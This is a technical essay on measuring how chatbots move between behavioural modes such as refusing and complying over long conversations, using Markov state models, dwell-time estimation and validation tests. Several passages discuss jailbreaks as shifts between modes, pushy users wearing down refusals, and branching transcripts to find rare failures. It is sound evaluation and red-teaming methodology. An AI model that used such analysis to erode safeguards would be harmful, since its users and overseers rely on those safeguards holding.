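The meaning of such a direction may change during the conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They replayed a scripted conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The direction still separated true from false answers about basic science, but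 it reversed for questions about chakras, so that the false answers lay on the "factual" side. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in a 4-billion-parameter one. An analyst who interpreted the same value along this direction the same way at turn 2 and turn 20 would pool transitions that should be kept separate.

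A researcher can use probe questions by copying the conversation at some point, asking the copy a fixed question, and then discarding the copy. This leaves the original conversation undisturbed and makes the answers comparable across turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) asks 25 such questions at set points in long coding sessions. Answers to its "relational" questions drifted seven times as much as answers to questions about identity, such as "What is your name?" A study that asked only identity questions would have found almost no drift.

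The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) questions language models privately about what they have discussed in a group chat. Among those that gave a false answer, 86.4% did so again when asked what they themselves believed, but 9.1% switched to the true one. Lampinen and colleagues note that the question itself may shift the model's activations, for example by changing the role the model is playing.

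Yes/no probes can also make a gradual change look like a jump between two modes. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), 83.3% of the readings were above 0.95 in magnitude on a scale from −1 to 1. Either quick jumps between two modes or a gradual change could produce this pattern. Suppose the log odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no") rise steadily from −10 to 10, by 2 each turn. Eight of the 11 readings then have a probability of "yes" below 2% or above 98%. The analyst should therefore check the log odds before concluding that the model jumped.

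### Two speakers and several clocks

*Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations* (Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman, 2026) treats a language model as a map from prompts to responses. Since these are different kinds of text, the matrix that approximates the map is generally rectangular. A rectangular matrix has singular values but not the eigenvalues needed to calculate implied timescales. To calculate these timescales, a researcher has to record the same kind of state at both ends of a transition, such as one reply and the next.

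The user writes a message between those replies, so the transition matrix describes the model and the user together. The same chatbot might refuse for 50 turns with a patient user and for five with a pushy one. Researchers can at least control how a conversation begins. Lampinen and colleagues saw similar changes in Gemma whether it wrote its side of the conversation or was given another model's. Researchers could therefore paste in a transcript that puts a model into a rare mode, then count how often it leaves that mode.

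The slowest variable in a set of embeddings may be the topic, since a user who asks for help with code will probably still be discussing code 20 turns later. If no conversation ever changes topic, the transition matrix splits into disconnected blocks, each with its own eigenvalue of 1, and every topic ranks above every behavior as a slow variable. Some researchers, including Ko and Geiping, subtract each topic's average embedding first. But this also removes any drift that the topic causes, and Lu and colleagues found far more persona drift in some topics than in others. Fitting a separate matrix for each topic would keep that information but leave less data for each matrix.

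If every message counts as a step, the speaker changes at each step, which gives an eigenvalue of −1. The formula for the implied timescale then fails because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The model's activations can alternate too. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, Gemma's representation of the facts flipped back and forth as it switched roles.

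Some cycles are unrelated to speakers. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds before. On a scale where 1 means an exact match, this similarity was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. The cycle persisted when they switched among four models or four prompts between rounds. They argue that a sentence is always a good paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so the model can easily return to it. When they also showed the model the version before the one it was paraphrasing and asked for something different from both, the cycle lengthened to three rounds.

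Tacheny also ran paraphrasing loops but saw no oscillation. The text settled into one cluster, while repeated negation produced no stable cluster. The two studies probably disagree about paraphrasing because they defined the state differently. Wang and colleagues compared texts character by character, whereas Tacheny compared embeddings, which are nearly the same for two alternating wordings with the same meaning.

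A negative eigenvalue is still informative. If a text switches between two wordings with probability 0.9 per round, the second eigenvalue is −0.8. With a lag time of two rounds, it becomes 0.64, which gives a timescale of 4.5 rounds. This timescale measures how long the alternation stays regular, but an analyst who used only even lag times would mistake the alternation for ordinary persistence.

The unit of time also needs to be defined, because studies count turns differently. Lampinen and colleagues count a whole exchange as a turn and borrow the chess term "ply" for a single message. Other studies count each message as a turn, so their "20 turns" may be only 10 exchanges. Measuring time in tokens would give longer replies more weight. If a refusal takes 30 tokens and an answer takes 300, a conversation in which half the replies are refusals has only 9% of its reply tokens in refusals.

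### Stacking recent turns

The memory lost in the refusal example is easy to recover with delay embedding, which means recording the previous label along with the present one. "Complies after refusing" and "complies after complying" then become separate states. The original labels had merged these two kinds of compliance, so separating them brings the timescale back up to 9.5 turns.

Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2023), in *Maximally predictive states*, give a rule for how many observations to stack. They combine K successive observations into one, divide the possible combinations into cells, estimate a transition matrix P, and compute the entropy rate

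h = −(1/δt) Σ πᵢ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ,

where δt is the time between observations and πᵢ is the long-run share of time spent in cell i. This measures how uncertain the next cell is, given the present one. Adding past observations lowers h for as long as they help with prediction, so they increase K until h stops falling. In the refusal example, using base-2 logarithms, h is 0.454 bits per turn with one label and 0.407 with two. A third label doesn't lower it any further, so two are enough.

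Their first test was a simulated particle that moves between two wells. Predicting its next position requires its velocity, but they recorded only its position. The entropy rate dropped abruptly once they stacked successive observations, because two successive positions give the velocity. They also tried the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, and recorded only one of them. Once they stacked about ten observations, the entropy rate matched the one they got from all three variables.

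Costa and colleagues had 20 million observations of the particle. A chatbot study might have only a few thousand turns, and the number of possible states grows quickly as labels are stacked. Four labels give 64 combinations over three turns and 1,024 over five. Once most combinations occur only once, each seems to determine what comes next, so the estimated entropy rate falls toward zero even if the labels are random. Costa and colleagues warn that using too many cells makes the estimate too low. For conversations, it would be safer to choose K, the number of stacked labels, by how well the model predicts held-out conversations. The practical limit is probably two or three.

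Stacking also can't recover information that the labels don't contain. If a user plans from the start to ask for something dangerous at turn 15, the first 14 labels may look like those of any other conversation.

### Regimes in reasoning traces

The most detailed attempt to find hidden modes in a language model's activations is a study of reasoning, *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025). Carson and Reisizadeh had eight models, released in 2023 and 2024, work through questions from seven benchmarks (their text lists eight). They recorded the final layer's activations at the end of each sentence, which gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 transitions. They used principal component analysis to reduce each state to 40 numbers, which kept about half of the variance.

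A single linear rule for predicting the next state explained 51% of the variance. Its errors formed several clusters, so Carson and Reisizadeh suspected that different rules applied at different times. Standard statistical criteria favored four clusters. They then fitted a switching model with four regimes, in which the 40-number state x changes according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + M_z x(t) + b_z + noise.

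Here z is the current regime, each regime has its own matrix M and offset b, and the regime follows a Markov chain. The model explained 68% on trajectories left out of the fit. In a separate comparison, the full model explained 74%, against 58% with only one regime and 60% without the reduction to 40 numbers.

The improvement is good evidence that one linear rule isn't enough, but much weaker evidence for modes. The regimes are different ways of moving, whereas a mode is a place where the trajectory stays. A model that alternated between setting up a step and carrying it out could switch regime with every sentence. The important quantity is how long each regime lasts. A regime that continues with probability 0.9 per sentence lasts ten sentences on average, compared with 1.3 if the model picks one of four regimes at random for each sentence. Carson and Reisizadeh withheld the fitted parameters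 as a precaution against misuse, so outsiders can't calculate how long their regimes last.

Their data are also poorly suited to measuring long stays. The average trajectory has only about four transitions, and they removed small movements as noise, although a model that stays in one place makes mostly small movements. Principal component analysis, which they used instead of a method such as tICA, may also have discarded slow changes.

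In a second experiment, which comes closer to dialogue, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading prompts on 12 themes, such as vaccination, into the reasoning of Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B. Each trajectory was about 50 sentences long, and after each sentence they used a probe question to measure whether the model accepted the false claim. The scores mostly stayed near 0 or rose sharply to near 1. A model with three regimes (factual, uncertain and misinformed) predicted Llama's final belief correctly 88% of the time, compared with 68% for an ordinary recurrent neural network.

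This looks more like a pair of modes, but the score comes from a true/false question, and a steady decline in log odds would produce the same pattern. The experimenters also chose when to introduce the misleading prompts, so the timing of the jumps depends partly on the design. To measure how stable the misinformed regime is, an experiment would have to stop the misleading prompts, continue for many turns, and count how often the model returns to its earlier regime.

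The fitted rules also don't transfer well from one model to another. Rules learned from Llama 2 70B on math problems explained 73% of the variance for that model, but only 48% for Mistral 7B on the same benchmark. A researcher would probably have to fit separate rules for each chatbot.

### Does theory guarantee a few modes?

In *How to Tame Your LLM*, Wyss (2025) argues that a small number of modes must exist. Wyss treats a language model as a point moving through a continuous space of meanings. A few leading eigenfunctions of the transfer operator divide this space into "semantic basins", and a jailbreak is a move from one basin to another. If this were right, researchers would know before collecting data that a statistical model with a few modes would fit.

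The argument needs several assumptions. The space must be closed and bounded, and the rule for moving through it must be smooth. The process must be ergodic, meaning that the share of time it spends in each region in the long run doesn't depend on where it starts. The operator must be compact, so only finitely many eigenvalues exceed any given positive size. There must also be a spectral gap between the first few eigenvalues and the rest.

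Compactness doesn't guarantee that gap. It allows three slow eigenvalues or 3,000, with or without a clear break after them, so we still have to measure the number of modes. It is also doubtful that the operator is compact. If the model always picks its most likely token, the motion is deterministic, and the operator preserves the size of every function at equilibrium. Such an operator can be compact only if the motion is confined to finitely many points. Wyss uses an averaged substitute in this case. Random sampling makes compactness more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

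Ergodicity is harder to defend for a chat, since a growing transcript never returns to an earlier state. It also contradicts Wyss's own corollary that the possible moves between basins form a graph without loops. An ergodic process keeps returning to every basin, but in such a graph a model that left a basin could never come back.

Wyss's definition of a basin also has a problem. It assigns each point to the eigenfunction with the largest absolute value there. In the earlier example with four kinds of reply, the eigenvector that separated the modes was +1 for refusals and −1 for answers. Taking absolute values erases that difference, so this rule couldn't distinguish refusals from answers.

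Wyss extends the theory to rules that change during a conversation, provided they change slowly relative to the spectral gap. A single message can break that condition, for example when a user who has been asking about chemistry homework mentions a plan to poison someone.

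## How well can transition probabilities be estimated from short conversations?

The earlier examples estimated the probability of going from state i to state j by dividing a count by its row's total:

p̂ᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ,

where cᵢⱼ is the number of pairs of turns in which j follows i. Trendelkamp-Schroer, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models*, call this the maximum likelihood estimate, because no other matrix makes the observed sequences more probable. It can still be far from the truth. A long-lived mode produces few exits to count, most conversations end before the mode does, and the way they begin can distort the counts.

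### Counting exits

Suppose a researcher records 200 conversations of 20 turns. Each contains 19 pairs of successive turns, or 3,800 in all. If the chatbot divides its time evenly between two modes, about 1,900 pairs begin in each. With an invented exit probability of 0.05 each way, the researcher sees about 95 exits from each mode. The standard error of each exit probability is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,900) = 0.005.

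The second eigenvalue is 1 minus the sum of the two exit probabilities, so its standard error is √2 times that of either probability, or 0.007. When the eigenvalue is near 0.90, changing it by 0.01 changes the implied timescale by about one turn. The estimated timescale is therefore 9.5 turns with a standard error of about 0.7, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Now suppose the exit probability is 0.005. The same 200 conversations contain about 10 exits from each mode, and the estimated timescale is 100 turns with a standard error of about 23. The likely overestimates are also larger than the likely underestimates. Most repeats of the study would find between 11 and 28 exits in total, and those two counts give timescales of 172 and 67 turns.

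Precision depends much more on the number of exits than on the number of turns. For a slow process, the relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total number of exits. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 exits, or about 1,000 conversations in the slower example.

If no exits are observed, we can still put an upper limit on the exit probability p. A mode survives N turns with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. After 1,900 turns without an exit, we can be 95% confident that p is below 0.0016, so the mean dwell time is more than about 630 turns. But this assumes that the exit probability is the same on every turn. A mode that only starts to break down after turn 30 would look permanent in any number of 20-turn conversations.

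### Pseudocounts and shortcuts

A Bayesian estimate gives a range of plausible matrices instead of a single one. The usual choice for each row is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of numbers that add up to 1. After the analyst has seen the counts, its density is proportional to

Πⱼ pᵢⱼ^(cᵢⱼ + αᵢⱼ − 1).

The numbers αᵢⱼ are pseudocounts, which affect the average of this distribution as if the analyst had seen αᵢⱼ transitions from i to j before collecting any data. Setting them all to 1 makes every possible row equally likely beforehand. With 10 exits in 1,900 turns, this choice puts the mean dwell time between about 100 and 350 turns with 95% probability, while the simple estimate is 190.

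Adding a pseudocount of 1 to every possible transition can make estimates badly wrong in a model with many states. Trendelkamp-Schroer and colleagues tested this uniform prior on a chain of 101 states, in which a single bottleneck state joins two groups of 50. Getting from one end of the chain to the other group takes 200,000 steps on average, but the estimate was about 2,000. The prior gives every state a pseudocount for jumping directly to each of the 50 states on the other side. In a simulation of ten million steps, each state has about 100,000 real counts, so the added jumps have a total probability of about 50/100,000 per step, and the model crosses after about 2,000 steps. Setting the pseudocounts to 0, which rules out transitions that never occurred in the data, gave an interval of 150,000 to 270,000 steps.

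In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Bowman recommends adding 1/N to every entry as a compromise, where N is the number of states, so that each row gains only one count in total. By the same arithmetic, the crossing time in the 101-state chain would then be about half the correct value instead of a hundredth of it.

With only two modes, pseudocounts matter most when exits are very rare. If 1,900 turns from each mode contain no exits, a pseudocount of 1 gives a timescale of about 950 turns and a pseudocount of 1/2 gives about 1,900. This twofold difference comes entirely from the prior, so it is better to report the 3/N upper limit on the exit probability.

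### Resampling whole conversations

The standard errors above treat turns as independent. Turns from the same conversation usually aren't, because they share a user, a topic and a growing transcript. Suppose the 95 exits from refusal all come from 19 conversations, each with five exits. If we treat turns as independent, the number of exits has a standard error of about 9.5. But a repeat of the study might easily include 15 or 23 such conversations instead of 19, and each one adds or removes five exits, so the standard error is actually about 21.

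Bootstrapping over conversations captures this. The researcher draws 200 conversations at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the timescale, repeat this about a thousand times, and use the spread of the results as the error bar. Wan and Voelz (2019), in *Adaptive Markov State Model estimation using short reseeding trajectories*, resample whole molecular trajectories in the same way. Drawing individual turns instead would break up the conversations that switch back and forth between modes and make the error bar too small.

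Longer lag times make the problem worse. With a lag of five turns, an analyst can count the pairs 1→6, 2→7, 3→8 and so on, so one switch at turn 10 appears in up to five pairs. Trendelkamp-Schroer and colleagues warn that treating these overlapping pairs as independent underestimates the uncertainty, while keeping only every fifth turn wastes data and often overestimates it. An analyst can use all the pairs by resampling whole conversations.

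The bootstrap fails when exits are very rare. If only three of the 200 conversations contain an exit, about 5% of the resamples contain none and give an infinite dwell time. If none of the conversations contain an exit, every resample gives the same infinite estimate, and the error bar is zero even though the true dwell time is still uncertain.

### Stays that outlast the conversation

The most natural estimate of a mode's dwell time, the average length of the stays observed from beginning to end, is far too low when conversations are short. Suppose every conversation starts in a mode with an exit probability of 0.05 per turn, so that the mean dwell time is 20 turns. Among the stays that end within a 20-turn conversation, the average is 8.5 turns. If the exit probability is 0.005 instead, the mean dwell time is ten times as long, at 200 turns, but the completed stays still average only 9.9.

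Stays that are unfinished when the conversation ends are right-censored, which means we know only their minimum length. The count-based estimate handles them correctly without adjustment, because each one adds its turns to the row total but no exit to the numerator.

Some chatbot researchers already treat conversations this way. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) records the first turn at which a model's safety score falls below a threshold, and treats dialogues that stay safe for all ten turns as censored. It estimates the chance of surviving past turn t with the Kaplan-Meier formula,

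S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of dialogues still safe just before turn i, dᵢ is the number that fail at that turn, and the product runs over all turns up to t. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does the same over 20 steps, and also fits a model in which the risk can differ at every step.

Unlike a Markov chain, the Kaplan-Meier formula doesn't assume a constant risk, but it can't extrapolate beyond the last turn. Extrapolation may be unwise anyway, since *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) found that the risk of a model's first inconsistent answer changes during a conversation. These studies also follow each conversation only to its first failure, so they don't measure how often a model recovers.

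All of these methods assume that the conversation ends for reasons unrelated to what would have happened next. That is true when the experimenter fixes the length in advance, but real users leave when they are bored, annoyed or satisfied. If the chance of quitting depends only on the current mode, quitting changes how much data comes from each mode but does not bias the estimated exit probabilities. The estimates are biased if, within the same mode, the conversations that users quit would have had different exit probabilities from those that continued.

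Suppose half the users are pushy and get a refusing chatbot to comply with probability 0.08 per turn, while the other half are casual and succeed with probability 0.02. If every conversation lasts 20 turns, pooling the first stays in refusal across users gives an estimated exit probability of about 0.04 per turn. If each casual user also has a 20% chance of giving up after every refusal, the estimate rises to about 0.06, even though the chatbot hasn't changed, because most of the remaining turns come from pushy users.

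### Where conversations start

A state in a Markov state model usually combines several situations with different exit probabilities, so the estimated transition probabilities depend on how often each situation occurs in the data. Researchers are therefore only partly right when they write, as they often do, that the data need not be in equilibrium because each row of the matrix uses only the turns that begin in that state.

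The earlier chatbot is an example of this. It returned to refusing with probability 0.5 after its first compliant reply, but only 0.05 once it had settled into complying. If every conversation starts with a refusal and lasts 20 turns, too many of the compliant replies are first ones, and the share of compliant replies followed by a refusal rises from 9.1% to 14.8%. The estimated two-state timescale then drops from 4.7 turns to 3.5, even with unlimited data. If the researcher instead starts from transcripts in which the model has complied for a long time, the estimated return probability is too low.

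Wan and Voelz simulated a particle that moves between two regions and found that the error in the estimated timescale depended on where they started the particle. The estimate was too long at short lag times when they started it at the center of each region, because the particle needed time to reach the boundary. The estimate was too short when they started it at random points spread evenly through each region.

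Nüske, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations*, calculated the size of this bias. In one example, every simulation is shorter than the slowest relaxation time, and 90% start in one well and 10% in the other. A two-state model badly misestimates the long-run share of each well at short lag times, and the error disappears only when the lag time approaches the relaxation time. With five states, it disappears at much shorter lag times. The paper also derives a corrected estimator that uses counts over two successive transitions. However, when Wan and Voelz tested this estimator on a different two-well system, it consistently underestimated the slowest timescale.

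For chats, dividing the states more finely seems the better remedy. Lag times can't be very long in a 20-turn conversation, and discarding the first ten turns of each would lose half the data. In the invented example, splitting "complies" into "newly complying" and "settled into complying" removes the bias completely.

### Modes that never connect

Sometimes no conversation in the data crosses between two groups of states, or the crossings go only one way. The transition matrix then splits into separate pieces, and the long-run share of time in each piece depends on where the researcher started the conversations. A common solution is to keep only the largest set of states that can all reach one another. In the roundtable, Giuseppe Giangreco and Amedeo Caflisch report that, for a simplified variant of protein G, this gave results closer to those of a very long reference simulation than a model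 of all the data did. But if a researcher is looking for rare failures in a chatbot, this step might discard the mode they want to find.

*Detecting Metastable Basins in High Dimensions via Marginal Trajectory Distribution Discrimination* (Jones-McCormick, 2026) shows how to find modes without observing any crossings between them. The method requires being able to start the system from any chosen state. It runs many short simulations from each of two starting states and trains a neural network to predict from the endpoint which state a simulation started in. The network is wrong about half the time if both states belong to the same mode, because the simulations mix, and almost always right if they belong to different modes.

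Jones-McCormick proves limits on how accurately the best possible classifier can tell two states apart. Suppose simulations have at most a 5% chance of leaving their mode, and those that stay end up with nearly the same distribution whatever their starting point (within 0.05, on a scale where 1 means no overlap). Then the classifier's error rate is at least 43% for two states in the same mode and at most 5% for two states in different modes. The full algorithm starts with many candidate states and merges every pair that the network can't tell apart.

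The tests included two ring-shaped modes hidden in 100 dimensions, most of them noise. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true modes and 0 is chance, the method scored 1.0, a VAMPnet 0.63 and a conventional Markov state model 0.22. But the conventional model did as well as the method on another 100-dimensional system.

To try this on a chatbot, a researcher could take one transcript in which the model refuses and another in which it complies, and continue each a few hundred times. If one transcript is about chemistry and the other about tax, the network will tell them apart by topic, however long the continuations run. Jones-McCormick saw something similar with alanine dipeptide. The method split the molecule's shapes into too many modes when given all 66 atomic coordinates, but drew a clear boundary between two modes when given only the two important angles. For chats, the network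 should probably receive only behavioral labels or scores. Even if it finds two modes, it doesn't measure how long they last, and if no continuation crosses between them, we still have only the 3/N limit.

### Does every transition balance its reverse?

Trendelkamp-Schroer and colleagues argue for imposing detailed balance when estimating a molecule's transition matrix, partly because this roughly halves the number of parameters to estimate. They simulated 1,000 three-state chains of 20 steps each, with a true third eigenvalue of 0.18. Estimates that imposed detailed balance averaged 0.18 with a spread of 0.04, while estimates without this constraint averaged 0.07 with a spread of 0.21.

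Giangreco and Caflisch warn against imposing detailed balance when the simulations haven't converged, which they say is almost always the case for large biological molecules. Imposing it usually introduces shortcuts that make the molecule seem faster than it is, though it can also make the molecule seem slower. They would impose it only on the largest connected set. Both sides agree that the molecule obeys detailed balance, but they disagree about whether an estimator should treat a limited set of counts as though it came from equilibrium.

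Wan and Voelz's results mostly support the warning. In their two-well test, they started equal numbers of simulations from every state. The standard estimator with detailed balance gave timescales that were too short, and its estimates of the time spent in each well got worse as they added data. Simple row-normalized counts gave good timescales once there were enough transitions. The best method imposed detailed balance using the true equilibrium shares, which nobody knows for a chatbot.

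Both sides reject the crudest method, counting every trajectory both forward and backward. Suppose a set of chats that all begin with refusals contains 100 switches from refusing to complying in 2,000 refusing turns, and 10 switches back in 1,000 complying turns. The probability of switching back is 0.01 per turn. Counting both ways raises the estimate to 0.053, so the complying mode appears to last 19 turns on average instead of 100.

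We also have to ask whether conversations satisfy detailed balance. The best evidence that they might comes from *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which covers two tasks. In one, the model receives a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on), such as "attitude", and has to produce another such word. In the other, an agent looks for a formula that fits a dataset, starting each step from an earlier formula. This second task gave 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas.

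Detailed balance implies that each state can be assigned a number, called its potential, such that the logarithm of the ratio between the forward and reverse transition probabilities for any two states equals the difference in their potentials. Song and colleagues fitted these potentials and found a correlation of 0.92 between the log ratios and the potential differences. The correlation was 0.97 in data simulated with exact detailed balance, and it fell to zero when they randomized where each transition led.

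This is good evidence of a tendency in that task, but the data are sparse. Only 2,551 of the formulas were a starting point more than once. The correlation covers 1,317 pairs with repeated transitions in both directions, while 18,935 pairs had transitions in only one direction. The word and number tasks gave weaker correlations, between 0.58 and 0.84. Two control agents, whose states were meaningless strings of numbers, had correlations of 0.37 and 0.43.

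More importantly, Song and colleagues define their states without the full history. An agent given only the current formula can move from formula A to formula B and later return to A with no record of having been there. A chatbot is given the whole transcript, so when it refuses after complying, its earlier answer is still in the context.

A two-state chain always satisfies detailed balance, because every move from one state to the other must eventually be followed by a move back. A chain with three or more states can violate it by cycling. Suppose a chatbot tends to go from refusing to hedging to complying, and then directly back to refusing. Each of these moves has probability 0.10 per turn, and each reverse move has probability 0.02. Imposing detailed balance would make all six probabilities 0.06. The timescale would hardly change (5.0 turns instead of 5.1), but the model would no longer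 show that the chatbot tends to reach compliance through hedging and return directly to refusing. It seems better to use row-normalized counts for conversations, and to test detailed balance rather than assume it.

### Copying transcripts

Chatbot researchers have a big advantage over people who study human conversations, because they can save a transcript at any turn and continue several copies of it separately. Researchers can do the same with simulated molecules. Schwantes and colleagues describe three waves of simulations in the β2 receptor study, in which researchers chose the starting points for the later waves from a model of the earlier ones. Transcripts are even easier to work with, because a researcher can write one by hand, whereas a realistic arrangement of thousands of atoms is hard to make up.

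Chemists call this adaptive sampling. *Extensible and Scalable Adaptive Sampling on Supercomputers* (2019) describes a simple rule that picks each new starting microstate with a probability inversely proportional to the number of earlier visits to it. *Choice of adaptive sampling strategy impacts state discovery* (2018) tests a similar rule with runs about as long as a typical test chat. It starts with five runs of 20 steps, then begins five more from the least-visited states, and continues for ten rounds.

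Continuing conversations that have already switched can greatly reduce the number of turns needed to observe returns. Suppose a chatbot switches from refusing to complying with probability 0.002 per turn and switches back with probability 0.02. In 200 ordinary conversations of 20 turns, all starting in refusal, we would expect about 60 complying turns and only one return. Suppose instead that the researcher runs 100 conversations, finds about four that have switched, and continues each of them 25 times for another 19 turns. Both approaches use about 4,000 turns, but the second gives around 1,600 complying turns and 32 returns.

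However, those 32 returns come from only four original transcripts. If one transcript contains an unusually persuasive argument, all 25 of its copies do too. The bootstrap should therefore resample each original conversation together with all its copies, and it would be better to have more than four originals. Choosing the restart points also introduces the starting bias described above, so the analyst shouldn't use the restarted data to estimate how common each mode is.

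Researchers can correct for this by giving each copy a weight. If they make ten copies of a transcript with weight 0.01, each copy gets 0.001, so the total stays the same. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use this method within single responses. They pause a few thousand partly written responses at intervals, group similar ones together, copy responses from the rare groups and drop some from the common ones. The resulting probability estimates are unbiased however they choose the groups.

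The gains were modest. For a toxic story ending with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping in the main comparison was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were did worse than ordinary sampling, because the early sentences did little to predict later toxicity. The best groupings used the model's internal activations at first and toxicity scores later. A researcher could apply the same method to the turns of a conversation, but would need some early sign that the conversation is about to switch modes.

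Other researchers copy conversations to find failures rather than to measure how often they happen. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, save snapshots of customer-service chats, go back to a turn where a different user message might have changed the outcome, and continue from there. In simulated airline bookings, two full conversations per task exposed failures in 37 tasks, and adding eight branches raised this to 44. But they pick whichever of three candidate user messages is least like the original. That is sensible for discovering a mode, but exit probabilities estimated from these branches would describe unusually varied users. To estimate exit probabilities for ordinary users, a researcher has to let the simulated user reply normally after each restart.

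## How can one check that an estimated timescale is right?

A timescale estimated at a single lag time can have a small error bar and still be wrong. If the states leave out something that matters, or some labels are mistaken, more data shrinks the error bar without correcting the estimate. Researchers who simulate molecules have two standard tests for this problem, and both compare estimates made at different lag times.

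### Looking for a plateau

The implied timescale test repeats the estimate at longer and longer lags. The analyst counts pairs of turns that are one turn apart, then two, then three, and builds a transition matrix T(k) for each lag k. The second eigenvalue λ(k) of each matrix gives a timescale:

t(k) = −k/ln λ(k).

If the states have the Markov property, every lag gives the same answer. Looking k turns ahead then amounts to applying the one-turn matrix k times, so T(k) = T(1)ᵏ. Each application multiplies an eigenvector of T(1) by its eigenvalue λ, so the eigenvalue at lag k is λᵏ, and the lag cancels:

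t(k) = −k/ln(λᵏ) = −k/(k ln λ) = −1/ln λ.

If a chatbot's second eigenvalue is 0.90 at lag 1, it is 0.59 at lag 5 and 0.35 at lag 10. All three values give a timescale of 9.5 turns, so a plot of timescale against lag is a flat line, or plateau.

In practice, a plot of the estimated timescale against the lag is flat only in the middle, if at all. Costa and colleagues simulated a particle in two wells and found that the longest timescale settled to a constant at a lag of about 5 seconds. At very long lags, only statistical noise was left, so the eigenvalue stopped shrinking and the timescale grew in proportion to the lag. Such growth can also occur when conversations follow different rules from one another.

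With detailed balance and plenty of data, imperfect states always make the estimated timescale too short. Noé, Wu and colleagues (2013) write in *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* that this error shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/lag, so the estimate usually rises toward its plateau as the lag increases. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Bowman writes that his laboratory isn't "super picky" about the test and mostly uses it to rule out very bad models.

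### What mislabeled turns do to the curve

Suppose a chatbot spends half its time refusing and half complying, and leaves each mode with probability 0.05 per turn. Its true timescale is 9.5 turns. A judge model labels the replies and gets a random 10% of them wrong.

We can write refusing as +1 and complying as −1. A label matches the true mode with probability 0.9 and otherwise has the opposite sign, so on average it equals 0.8 times the true value. The correlation between two labels k turns apart is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9ᵏ, or 0.64 × 0.9ᵏ. When both labels are equally common, this correlation is the second eigenvalue.

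| Lag in turns | Observed eigenvalue | Apparent timescale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 1.8 turns |
| 5 | 0.378 | 5.1 turns |
| 10 | 0.223 | 6.7 turns |
| 20 | 0.078 | 7.8 turns |

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the timescale estimated at lag 1 is five times too short, because the labels change on 21% of turns while the chatbot switches modes on only 5%.

The estimate comes within 5% of the truth only at a lag of about 80 turns. In a 20-turn dialogue the longest possible lag is 19, and each dialogue contains only one pair of turns that far apart. With 200 dialogues, the expected estimate at that lag is 7.8 turns, but an error of one standard error in the eigenvalue could put it anywhere from about 4.6 to 10.3. The curve is still rising at the longest available lag, so a study of 20-turn dialogues may not show the plateau.

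Ngo, Lin and Perez (2023), in *Improving Estimation of the Koopman Operator with Kolmogorov-Smirnov Indicator Functions*, derive the same kind of formula for a two-state system observed through a noisy measurement. In one of their simulations, the true timescale was 5,000 steps, but with heavy noise the estimate was still at least 20% too short at a lag of 10,000 steps.

However, a rising curve can have more than one cause. The earlier chatbot often went back to refusing after its first compliant reply. Its labels were perfect, but treating "newly complying" and "settled into complying" as one state gives apparent timescales of 4.7, 8.0, 8.7 and 9.1 turns at lags of 1, 5, 10 and 20. A chatbot with no such memory would produce almost exactly the same curve if the judge mislabeled 2.5% of turns. To tell the two apart, someone has to read a sample of the replies and check the labels.

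### The Chapman-Kolmogorov test

The Chapman-Kolmogorov test checks the model's predictions instead of its timescale. The analyst estimates the transition matrix at one lag and multiplies it by itself to predict where the system will be several lags later, then compares the prediction with transitions counted directly over that longer interval. *Efficient estimation of rare-event kinetics (2014)* describes the usual version, which compares the predicted and observed probabilities that the system is in the state where it started.

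The following are the probabilities, for the chatbot with the 10% judge, that a reply labeled as a refusal is followed by another a given number of turns later.

| Turns later | Predicted from the one-turn matrix | Counted directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 67% | 76% |
| 5 | 53% | 69% |
| 10 | 50% | 61% |

In the model, the effect of earlier turns fades far too quickly. Two hundred dialogues of 20 turns contain 3,000 pairs of turns that are five apart, more than enough to detect a gap of 16 percentage points. Dialogues can therefore show that a model is wrong even when they are too short to give the right timescale.

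The Chapman-Kolmogorov test can also reveal memory in systems that look simple. A DNA hairpin is either folded or unfolded, but *A Toolbox for Quantifying Memory in Dynamics Along Reaction Coordinates (2021)* compared its measured motion with the test's prediction and found memory lasting more than about 10 milliseconds. The published comparison for chatbots, between a two-state chain and agreement curves, is less demanding because it uses averages over conversations.

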